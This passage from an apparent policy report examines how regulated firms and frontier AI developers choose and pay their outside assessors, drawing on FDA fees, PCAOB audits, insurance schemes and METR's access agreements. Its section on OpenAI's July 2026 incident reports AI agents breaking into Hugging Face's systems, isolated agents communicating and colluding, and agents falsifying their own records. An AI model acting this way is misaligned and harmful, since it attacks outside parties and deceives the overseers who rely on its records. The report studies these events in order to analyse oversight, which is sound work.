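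There is some evidence that the deadlines affected decisions. In 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed their data. Even if they were right, the deadline would be the cause, not the fee, and a legislature could set the same deadline for a tax-funded agency.

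Defenders of the fees note that FDA reviews were very slow before 1992 and that patients also suffer when a good drug arrives late. The agency holds public meetings and consults patient groups before each renewal of the fees. But patients don't pay the fees, and the agency needs their agreement less than it needs the industry's.

### Choices in building a pool

Contributions have to be compulsory. If firms can leave the pool, a large contributor can threaten to leave over a verdict it dislikes, and the pool's managers may then pressure the assessor. This danger is greatest in an industry with few firms. Suppose twenty firms each need an assessment that costs $1.0m, the authority back-checks four of them at $0.5m each, and administration costs $1m. The pool needs $23m a year. An equal split would charge each firm $1.15m, which a small firm may not be able to afford. If the cost is split by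 revenue, a firm with 40% of the industry's sales pays $9.2m, and the pool would struggle to cover its costs without that firm. A reserve worth a year's spending would make such a firm's threats less effective.

A common fund is also a better way to help small firms than the discounts the European Commission has proposed for medical devices, because the fund can charge a small firm half as much and still pay its assessor in full. Similarly, the FDA waives the application fee for a small company's first drug.

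A common fund also needs a rule for setting assessors' pay. A flat fee suited Gujarat's textile plants because most of them were alike. With more varied firms, it would overpay for simple assessments and tempt assessors to cut corners on difficult ones. Hourly pay would reward assessors for taking longer. The authority can partly avoid both problems by fixing a fee scale, based on the firm's size and the complexity of its products, before it assigns an assessor. It should consult firms about the cost of the work, but it can keep deadlines and standards out of that discussion, unlike the FDA in its negotiations.

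Assigning assessors by lot protects firms and the public from each other and from the official in charge. A regulator that wants to show quick approvals or avoid a scandal may also prefer lenient assessors. Gujarat's software keeps the regulator from acting on that preference, provided that outsiders can verify the draw. The draw doesn't improve the assessors, so the authority still needs back-checks to find and remove the lenient ones.

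Firms with unusual products need an assessor who understands those products. The authority can group assessors by expertise and choose at random among those qualified to assess the firm, as Gujarat did when it reserved its most polluting plants for engineering colleges. A firm that objects to the assessor chosen should have to give a reason, such as a conflict of interest. If only two assessors have the necessary skills, choosing between them at random adds little unpredictability, and each can expect to assess the firm again soon. The common fund would then do more for independence by paying to train a third.

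## Inspecting assessors and making them liable

Most regimes let the firm choose its assessor and try to make false verdicts unprofitable. They can inspect assessors more closely, which raises the chance of catching a false pass, or increase what an assessor loses if caught. In the invented example, an adverse report costs the assessor $0.64m in expected profit, so honesty is more profitable once the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds $0.64m.

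| Chance of detecting a false pass | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | $64m |
| 5% | $12.8m |
| 10% | $6.4m |
| 20% | $3.2m |
| 50% | $1.3m |

Raising a fine costs a legislature nothing, while every inspection costs money, but heavier fines can't always replace inspections because an assessor can't pay more than it owns. If the assessor in the example has $4m, a fine of $12.8m deters it no more than a fine of $4m, and inspectors must catch 16% of false passes before false passes stop being profitable. Lawyers call a firm that can't pay what it owes judgment-proof. Its owners can also close it and start another, unless the licensing authority keeps track of people as well as firms.

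Fixed fines also become too small when clients are large. Enron paid Andersen $52m in 2000. If every amount in the example were 52 times as large, the penalty would need to be about $670m at a 5% chance of detection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act originally capped the PCAOB's fines on audit firms at $15m per violation, even for deliberate or reckless conduct.

### How the PCAOB inspects

The PCAOB inspects audit firms with 100 or more listed clients every year and the others at least once every three years, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). Six firms currently get yearly inspections. Inspectors pick some of a firm's audits, mostly by risk and a few at random, and examine only the work on selected areas, most often revenue.

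Part I.A of the public report lists audits in which the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. In its report on Deloitte, the PCAOB (2026) warns that such a deficiency does not necessarily mean that the accounts were materially wrong. For example, an audit is deficient if the auditor never checked the stock in a warehouse, even if the client's figure was right. Inspection therefore mainly measures how carefully auditors worked, and is a weaker measure of whether they gave in to a client.

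Inspectors' criticisms of a firm's quality control stay secret unless the firm fails to fix them within 12 months, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on KPMG. This gives the firm a strong reason to fix them, but investors never learn about a serious weakness that it corrected in time. The firm also sees a draft of the whole report and has 30 days to contest it with the board. It can then ask the SEC to review the findings before publication.

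The PCAOB can punish serious violations by fining a firm, barring individuals from audit work or revoking the firm's registration. In 2024 it fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25m, its largest penalty at the time, after widespread cheating in internal training exams. The law keeps disciplinary cases confidential until they end. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) reports that the SEC's chief accountant has said audit firms drag cases out so that the public learns of them only years later.

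An average client's audit is unlikely to be inspected. In 2025 the PCAOB reviewed 312 audits at the six largest firms. More than 6,500 public companies needed an audit in 2024, according to SEC Commissioner Crenshaw's *Statement In Support Of The PCAOB's 2025 Budget*. The 312 audits equal about 5% of that number, and reviews at smaller firms raise the share. Audits of risky clients are more likely to be inspected, but inspectors who examine a few areas of an audit can still miss a false verdict.

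### Whether inspection improves audits

Some of the best evidence comes from foreign companies listed in the United States. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect their auditors, but several governments, including China's until 2022, refused to let it in. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016) compares auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The inspectable auditors more often warned that a client might fail and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' internal controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. The two groups had not differed noticeably before inspections began, so a lasting difference between the countries can't easily explain the result.

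Clients that choose their auditors push them to issue too few warnings, and inspection led auditors to issue more. This effect also appeared in countries that already had their own audit regulator. The warnings did not necessarily become more accurate, because an auditor who expects an inspection may also warn too often to protect itself.

Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, studied the effect of inspections using the different times at which they started for different auditors and clients. A company's share price reacted significantly more strongly to unexpected earnings once its auditor came under the new inspection regime. Investors apparently trusted the figures more, though this doesn't prove that the figures had improved.

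A good inspection report can help an auditor's clients raise money. *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* (Shroff, 2019) found that after an auditor received a report without deficiencies, its clients raised additional outside capital worth 1.4% of their assets and increased investment by 0.5% of assets.

In the United States, a bad inspection report is less likely to drive clients away. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* cites earlier studies that found little sign of clients leaving a criticised auditor. A company that wants a lenient auditor has no reason to leave, and may even find the report encouraging. Yet the paper itself found that auditors whose internal control audits had more deficiencies later issued more adverse opinions on clients' internal controls. Critical reports also damage the careers of the auditors involved, which may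 offset some of a partner's personal interest in keeping the client.

The possibility of an inspection may have more effect than the resulting report. *Audit Regulation and Debt Financing*, a study of borrowing by companies outside the United States, found that the threat of inspection for auditors mattered more than the later effect on the clients of those inspected. If so, a regulator with a small budget would do better to keep every assessor at risk of inspection than to inspect a few in great depth.

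### Falling deficiency rates at a shrinking regulator

The large firms' inspection results have improved quickly. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Audits inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 64 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 64 |
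| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 64 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 29 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 27 |

Results elsewhere are worse. The PCAOB found problems in 39% of the audits it inspected in 2024, and in about half of the inspected audits by eight mid-sized firms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025). The 2025 figure for audits of brokerage firms was 66%, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

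The combined rate for the four largest firms fell from 20% to 8% in one year. CLS Blue Sky Blog calculates that such a fall would happen by chance only once in 14,000 times, and suggests that the regulator has probably become more lenient. The dates of the four reports span nine weeks, whereas the previous year's reports all had the same date. The blog suggests that some firms may have persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings, but describes this as speculation.

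There are other explanations. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, and preliminary findings already pointed to better results in 2025, before the board's present chairman took office. The inspectors may also have chosen different audits. The PCAOB selects most audits by risk, although the calculation of the odds treats them as a random sample, so a change in selection could move the rate without any change in the firms' work. Outsiders could follow the trend much more reliably if the PCAOB published a separate rate for the audits it picks at random.

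The suspicion arose because so much changed at the PCAOB at once. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, retired from EY in 2019 after forty years there, according to the SEC. Auditing experience is useful in that job, but it makes the board's independence from the largest firms harder to demonstrate.

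The PCAOB's budget and staff are shrinking too. It planned to end 2026 with 817 employees, 47 fewer than a year earlier (PCAOB, *Statement in Support of the Board’s 2026 Budget*). Its board has approved a $350m budget for 2027, about 3% less than for 2026, but the SEC still has to approve it (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). In August 2026, the PCAOB was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

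The PCAOB keeps its legal powers to inspect and discipline but is changing how it uses them. Its chair, Logothetis, wants inspectors to concentrate on each firm's system of quality control and to use individual audits mainly to confirm how that system works, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*. This could uncover faults that affect thousands of audits. It is less likely to reveal a partner who followed every procedure but still accepted a client's doubtful estimate, because an inspector has to read the audit file to find that.

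The SEC is building its own team to pursue auditors and may take over much of the PCAOB's enforcement work, though it hasn't said it will. The PCAOB split its enforcement division into five specialised units in November 2026 (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*).

### Lawsuits by investors

Investors who lose money on false accounts can sue the auditor, so it may owe damages on top of any official fine. In the United States their chances depend on how they bought their shares. When a company sells new shares to the public, an auditor whose client's accounts were wrong must show that it investigated reasonably. Investors who bought on the ordinary market must usually prove that the auditor knew the accounts were false or was reckless. Since 1995, an auditor who did not act knowingly has generally had to pay only the part of the loss it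 was responsible for.

Other countries limit liability differently. In 1990 Britain's highest court held that a company's auditor normally owes no duty of care to individual investors who rely on the audit when buying shares. Germany caps liability for ordinary negligence in the audit of a listed company at €16m. In the litigation over the PIP implants, courts also disagreed about the liability of notified bodies.

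These limits exist because thousands of people can rely on one audit, and their losses may be hundreds of times the fee. If auditors had to pay for all those losses after an honest mistake, they might refuse risky clients or fill their reports with warnings. But a rule that requires proof of knowledge or recklessness excuses many auditors who deceived themselves, and Moore and colleagues think self-deception is the usual problem. Under a negligence rule, a court can hold those auditors liable because it asks what a careful auditor would have done and doesn't need to establish what they believed.

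Enron's collapse shows how little an assessor may be able to pay. Investors recovered about $7.2 billion, mostly from banks that had helped finance the company. Andersen's American firm, which had audited Enron, paid $72.5 million, about 1% of the total.

### Why Andersen's reputation did not restrain it

Andersen's partners had little reason to expect another scandal to destroy the firm, because earlier ones had not cost it its other clients. In 2001 it paid $110m to settle claims by investors in Sunbeam, an appliance maker, and a $7m fine over its audits of Waste Management, a rubbish collector, and it was still one of the five largest audit firms in the world. DeAngelo's argument implied that Andersen should have been hard to influence, since Enron supplied less than 1% of its revenue, but this depends on partners fearing that a scandal would lose them the rest. A firm's reputation also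 does little to restrain a partner who expects to retire before problems in the accounts are discovered.

An authority can credibly threaten to withdraw an assessor's licence only if others are ready to take over its clients. Andersen's clients left in 2002, when prosecutors charged the firm with obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Only four firms can now audit the largest companies, which makes it harder for a government to close another. When KPMG admitted in 2005 that it had sold illegal tax shelters, prosecutors accepted a payment of $456m instead of putting the firm on trial.

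### Letting an insurer choose the auditor

Joshua Ronen, an accounting professor at New York University, proposed after Enron's collapse that companies insure their investors against losses from false accounts. Under his plan, called financial statement insurance, a company asks insurers for offers. An insurer examines the company and states how much cover it would sell and at what premium. The shareholders vote on how much to buy, and the company publishes the amount of cover and the premium. The insurer then hires and pays the auditor, and the cover takes effect only if the auditor approves the accounts.

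The insurer pays claims if the auditor approves false accounts, so it has a reason to want a strict auditor. Suppose false accounts would cost it $200m in claims, and the yearly chance of this is 3% with a superficial audit and 1% with a thorough one. The thorough audit then saves $4m a year in expected claims, so the insurer gains even if that audit costs $1m more. The published premium also helps investors, because a high premium is a sign that the insurer, which has money at stake, distrusts the accounts.

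The plan leaves some conflicts of interest. If the auditor discovers that last year's accounts were wrong, the insurer that covered them faces a claim, so it may prefer an auditor who doesn't check earlier years. The company still chooses its insurer, so an insurer could win clients by promising an undemanding auditor, although it would risk its own money. Very large frauds are another problem, because an insurer that covers at most $200m would pay the same for a $20 billion loss as for a $200m one.

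Insurers could at least estimate the usual risks, since decades of corrected accounts and lawsuits show how often companies misreport and what it costs. No country has made the plan its standard system, so there is no direct evidence of how insurers would choose.

### Requiring AI developers to insure

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, a 2026 essay from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), applies a similar idea to frontier AI. Several current proposals would license private organisations to certify AI developers but let the developers select and pay them. The essay recommends requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, so that whoever judges the risk has capital at stake.

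Insurers may also pay for safety work that no single developer would fund. LawAI has published an argument that compares this with fire insurance. A fireproof house also protects the neighbours, so its owner gets only part of the benefit. A company that insures most of the street benefits whenever a fire is kept from spreading. An insurer of several AI developers could similarly gain from research that makes all their models safer.

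The most serious objection is that losses could far exceed what an insurer can pay. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and its insurer can pay at most $5 billion. An assessment that halves the risk saves society $50 million a year in expected damage but saves the insurer only $2.5 million. If the assessment costs $10 million, the insurer won't buy it. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that developers could raise more cover through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. A government guarantee for the largest losses would make insurance easier to sell, but it would remove the insurer's reason to prevent those losses.

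The insurer also cares only about damage for which a court would hold the developer liable. Under current American law, victims must generally prove that the developer failed to take an established precaution that would have prevented the harm (Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*). Few precautions are established in such a new industry, so victims may go uncompensated for much of the harm. A legislature that wants insurers to act as assessors would therefore first have to settle what developers are liable for.

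Competition between insurers could bring back the problem that insurance is meant to solve, because developers who choose their insurer can look for one that asks few questions. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes research on other industries where insurers underpriced risks to gain customers, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. Trout proposes mandating insurance only for catastrophic risks. The mandate would forbid developers to insure themselves through subsidiaries and would encourage a single specialised insurer for the few major developers, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though the company did not fund the research.

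A single insurer prevents firms from shopping around, but if it is a mutual, the firms it assesses would own it. Members share one another's losses, which gives each a reason to watch the others. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites large American law firms, which compete fiercely and still insure one another. But AI developers might not want rivals to see their safety problems, and all of them would gain from low standards if the insurance did not cover most of a disaster's cost. Trout (2024) avoids this conflict by proposing a compulsory public programme that charges developers a risk-based fee for each large training run.

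The lack of loss data makes all these schemes hard to price. Suppose an insurer covers ten developers for five years, and each year each developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster. The insurer then has a 95% chance of seeing no disasters. If the true risk is ten times as high, it still has a 60% chance of seeing none. An insurer that charges a tenth of the right premium could therefore look successful for years and take clients from a more careful competitor.

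Insurance against cyberattacks is a discouraging precedent. LawAI explains that victims often kept attacks secret, so insurers did not know how frequent or expensive they were. The market took roughly 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a way to verify their clients' safeguards, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Some insurers are already withdrawing from AI. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for permission to limit what they pay for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

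Without data on past losses, an insurer can price the risk only by examining the developer's models and safeguards. Its assessors would need full access to both. A developer that dislikes their questions could switch to an insurer that asks for less, unless the law sets a minimum that developers must show every insurer.

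## How AI developers' outside assessors are appointed and paid today

As of late 2026, frontier AI developers still choose most of their outside assessors and decide what each can examine and for how long. Some of these assessors charge nothing, but they still depend on the developer for access.

### Who invites the assessors and who pays them

METR tests new models before release and reviews developers' risk reports. Developers invite it, and donors pay for its work. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. In May 2025, Apollo advised against releasing an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Anthropic published the advice in its report on the model and released a later version. Anthropic could have ignored the advice, because an invited assessor has no power to stop a release.

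Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do similar work with public money, so they don't need fees from developers. Neither began with a legal power to demand access to a model, so they test unreleased models under voluntary agreements, such as those CAISI's predecessor signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. CAISI needed no agreement to test models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, because anyone can download them. It could therefore criticise DeepSeek without risking its access, although a US agency may have its own reasons to find fault with a Chinese competitor.

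Commercial firms work for AI developers as they do for other clients. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help check its findings after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Anthropic is arranging for Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, to test its models. Accenture also helps companies adopt Anthropic's models under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture could therefore lose more than the testing fee if it fell out with Anthropic, as Andersen could have lost consulting income from Enron.

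### What an unpaid assessor can lose

METR makes no profit from developers, so the hypothetical calculation for auditors would miss its reason to please them, which is access to their models. Its donors fund it to study the most advanced models, and only a handful of companies make them. An audit firm with 50 clients can replace one that leaves, but METR can't study OpenAI's unreleased models anywhere else.

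Developers also decide when to ask for a review. Anthropic's 2026 safety policy requires an outside review of a risk report if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the report "significantly redacted", according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, so Anthropic judges whether its own redactions are extensive enough to require a review. It has also asked for reviews voluntarily. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts so METR could see what the public would miss, but METR still had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust.

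Personal ties create another kind of dependence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes this disclosure and argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. People also move between developers and assessors. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and the UK institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, used to work at OpenAI. Much of the expertise in testing frontier models comes from the companies that build them, so a ban on hiring their former staff would leave assessors short of skilled people.

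An assessor who used to work for the developer may also still own shares in it, and a harsh report could lower their value. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. This rule is easier to enforce than one about friendships, and it matters more now that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. But it doesn't stop an evaluator from hoping for a job at the company, which might come with shares.

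### The investigation of OpenAI's agents

The clearest evidence of how access can influence an assessor comes from an investigation in August 2026. During an internal test that July, AI agents run by OpenAI on its own models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI held most of the records of what the agents had done.

The Decoder reported that METR publicly called on 28 July for independent inquiries into serious incidents, ideally conducted or at least reviewed by outside researchers. The next day METR agreed with OpenAI to examine this incident, though no public authority had ordered an investigation. OpenAI (2026) announced in an update that day that METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, would assess the agents' behaviour and publish their terms, scope and findings.

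METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist did the work at OpenAI's offices.

| Matter | Terms of the investigation |
|---|---|
| Fee | None, but OpenAI gave free use of its models worth about $400,000 |
| Time | Two days planned; six days in three visits |
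| Questions | Seven agreed in advance, one of them added by OpenAI |
| Records | Supplied by OpenAI; investigators could ask for more but not search its systems |
| Staff | Nine OpenAI researchers interviewed in some depth |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms |

The seven questions covered what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they worked together or hid their actions. The investigators could not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. They also could not study how training had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The report therefore describes the agents in detail but contains very little about OpenAI, which ran them.

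### More records after a critical draft

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts of agents' work, then about 200 more, and a large set of messages between agents. In their first draft, the investigators warned that they couldn't draw confident conclusions because they had too little time and didn't know how complete the records were. On 3 August they sent OpenAI a list of further records that would help. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing records because collecting the rest would take substantial extra time, and METR agreed on condition that the report described the gap.

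According to the second draft, dated 7 August, the transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the check, put the share at roughly 30%, and invited the investigators back to study a fuller set. The final set of about 1,300 transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board. On this third visit, the investigators learned that agents had successfully falsified small parts of their own records, which they had not discovered in two days with the first transcripts.

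The right to publish these limits seems to have given the investigators some bargaining power. They couldn't force OpenAI to supply more transcripts, but if it hadn't, the public would have read that the investigation had missed most of the activity. This pressure works only if the company cares how the report looks and the assessor can tell what is missing.

The investigators also depended on OpenAI for their tools, which they ran on the free credits they received in place of a fee. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. The same model had taken part in the break-in. METR reports that these agents made errors, often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing, and might have lied without being caught, though it found no specific case of lying.

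### How future access affected the report

OpenAI reviewed several drafts before publication. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private report, and removed some figures to protect trade secrets. The investigators revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. The published report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

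In a footnote, METR says that it relies on good working relationships with developers. The investigators knew that a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and this "impacted judgment calls" about drafting, editing and redactions, though they stand by their substantive claims. This happened even though nobody had paid for the work or threatened to withdraw access. By contrast, METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol said that OpenAI's review had softened no wording.

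METR deserves credit for the admission, since few financial auditors disclose that a client's goodwill affected their drafting. But research on auditors by Moore and colleagues suggests that people are bad at judging how much an interest has influenced them. The investigators can report only the choices they remember making, and readers can't compare the published text with one written by someone who wouldn't need OpenAI's permission again.

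The report was still unflattering. It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also benefited from the arrangement, because it could tell the public that outsiders had examined the incident. OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August. The investigators had not seen that report beforehand and did not check its claims, so their work can't be treated as endorsing OpenAI's account.

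### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic immediately committed to this, and OpenAI promised a similar approach.

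Agreeing on terms took longer. In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. On 14 October, METR publicly asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to disclose redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the company had recently become more open, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Press coverage may have helped METR, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

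Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or details of how the models are built. Anthropic plans three levels of access for its evaluators.

| Level | What the evaluator can see | Publication | Evaluator in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
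| First | Material for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can object publicly | None named |
| Third | Roughly what an employee sees | Similar to the second level | METR |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this first review, so SecureBio has a reason to be agreeable. Anthropic could reduce this pressure by stating in advance what SecureBio must do to get the additional access and rights.

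METR's terms with Anthropic are much better than those it had at OpenAI in August. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or practices. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly disagree with them as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. Unlike the members of Boeing's ODA unit, METR's staff are not paid or promoted by the company they assess.

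Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which public examiners work permanently inside large banks, but the comparison omits who appoints the examiners. A bank can't choose its examiners or send them away, but Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR, as Gyges points out. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people for the task and concludes that it can't be a meaningful check. Anthropic published the terms a month after this criticism appeared. They address part of it by protecting METR's right to publish, but they don't make METR's access permanent.

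METR is still some check on Anthropic, because expelling it would hurt the company. Anthropic made its promise in public, and people would ask what METR had found. But Anthropic could let the agreement lapse at a quiet moment, or gradually narrow what "employee-like" means. METR would notice that narrowing before outsiders did, so its freedom to describe its access matters as much as its freedom to report risks.

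### A report with many redactions

METR published its next major report on Anthropic on 5 November. It found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, which was awkward because Anthropic's chief executive had just called for a slower pace. Earlier that year, Anthropic had invited METR to do the study, which it treats as separate from the embedded team's work. Anthropic let METR interview researchers and see test scores for unreleased models.

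Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote "We redacted a lot" in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would increase the danger METR was describing.

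His second reason is serious, since a rival could use such details whether or not Anthropic benefits from hiding them. But Anthropic, which gains from secrecy, also decided how much of it safety required. The embedded team's right to contest redactions would help only if METR used it, which would mean arguing in public with the company whose offices it works in. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that such disputes are common, because the information a company most wants to protect can also be relevant to a model's risks.

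### The external auditor in the White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls work. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

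Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor prescribes a testing method. Each company therefore selects its own assessor. The signatories also plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, so the assessed firms will help write the standards for their own assessment.

The board committee resembles the audit committee of a listed company. It oversees the auditor's work, receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems, but the accord doesn't give it an audit committee's power to appoint and pay the auditor. The accord doesn't specify who can appoint or dismiss the auditor, so managers could do both. It also doesn't require any report to the public or the government.

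At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and said they would aim for their board committees to meet by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Anthropic presents its work with outside evaluators as part of keeping the accord, but METR works unpaid, so it has not been hired in the usual sense. If the other companies hire consultancies, one company could have an unpaid evaluator with a right to publish while another has a paid adviser who reports only to the board, both under the same promise.

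Six companies each need an assessor within four weeks of the meeting, and few organisations can do the work. With so little time, a company is likely to turn to a firm it already employs for something else.

### Why developers want to keep the choice

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, described its members' approach in a 2025 report on third-party assessments. The report assumes that the developer decides whether, when and how deeply to involve an assessor. The reasons it gives concern expertise, method and security.

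Few outside organisations can test frontier models rigorously and safely, and even fewer people know both how to test AI and a field such as biology. There are no agreed technical standards, so two assessors may test the same model in ways that make their results impossible to compare. A developer that knows its model and the likely dangers can look for an assessor suited to both. It can also wait until a test is likely to be informative, instead of paying for a full assessment of a model that is far from any dangerous threshold.

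Security is the strongest of these reasons. An assessor may need a version of a model without its usual safeguards, or documents that would help a competitor or an attacker. The Forum wants assessors to prove that they can protect such material before they get it, and to receive only the minimum they need. The worry is reasonable, since METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier that year, although the key worked only for models that were already public.

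All of this shows that somebody must screen assessors and match them to the work, but not that the developer must do it. A licensing authority could test an assessor's security and expertise, as authorities already do for the notified bodies that certify medical devices. The Forum's point about scarcity is harder to answer, because random assignment adds little when only two or three organisations qualify. Developers could help end the scarcity, but each has little reason to fund assessors it might not be able to choose.

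The Forum also uses "third-party assessment" more broadly than the ISO/IEC vocabulary does. One of its three categories, supplementation, covers outside experts who design tests for the developer's internal use. Under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, this is a first-party check if the developer controls those experts. The other two categories are closer to independent assessment. In confirmation, an outsider checks the developer's tests and reasoning, and in robustness, the outsider applies different methods. Even there, the Forum accepts that a company's own staff can sometimes do the open-ended testing if they are independent enough of the original team. A developer's statement that third parties assessed its model can therefore mean anything from an outsider's own investigation to a few days of specialist help.

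The report lists independence of judgement as a feature of good assessment, but it doesn't discuss how being chosen by the developer might affect that judgement. It calls for accreditation of assessors and a stable way to fund them, and warns that without clear funding the field can't grow to the size it needs. Its members were free to choose their assessors when they wrote those recommendations, and they would still be free to do so under accreditation.

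## What AI laws and bills say about choosing the assessor

The EU AI Act, California's new laws on AI auditors and the leading bill in the US Congress all let AI developers choose their regular outside assessors, with a narrow exception in Europe. They differ in whether an assessment is compulsory, who licenses the assessor and who sees the report. The federal bill would go furthest, by licensing independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate, and having them report directly to the government.

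### A voluntary designation in California

California's governor signed two laws on AI assessors on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to draw up criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Some commentary wrongly reports that the bill failed, and some summaries still describe an earlier version. That version, analysed in the California Assembly's *SB 813*, would have created a special commission on AI standards.

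Designation under SB 813 works much like accreditation. An applicant must show that it is competent and explain its methods. The agency must consider whether the applicant manages its conflicts of interest and reaches its conclusions free from the assessed firm's control. The independent verification organization (IVO) may charge the firm "reasonable market rates", but the payment can't depend on the result.

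The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The competitors may stop one another from shaping the criteria to suit a single firm, but they all benefit if the criteria are easy to meet.

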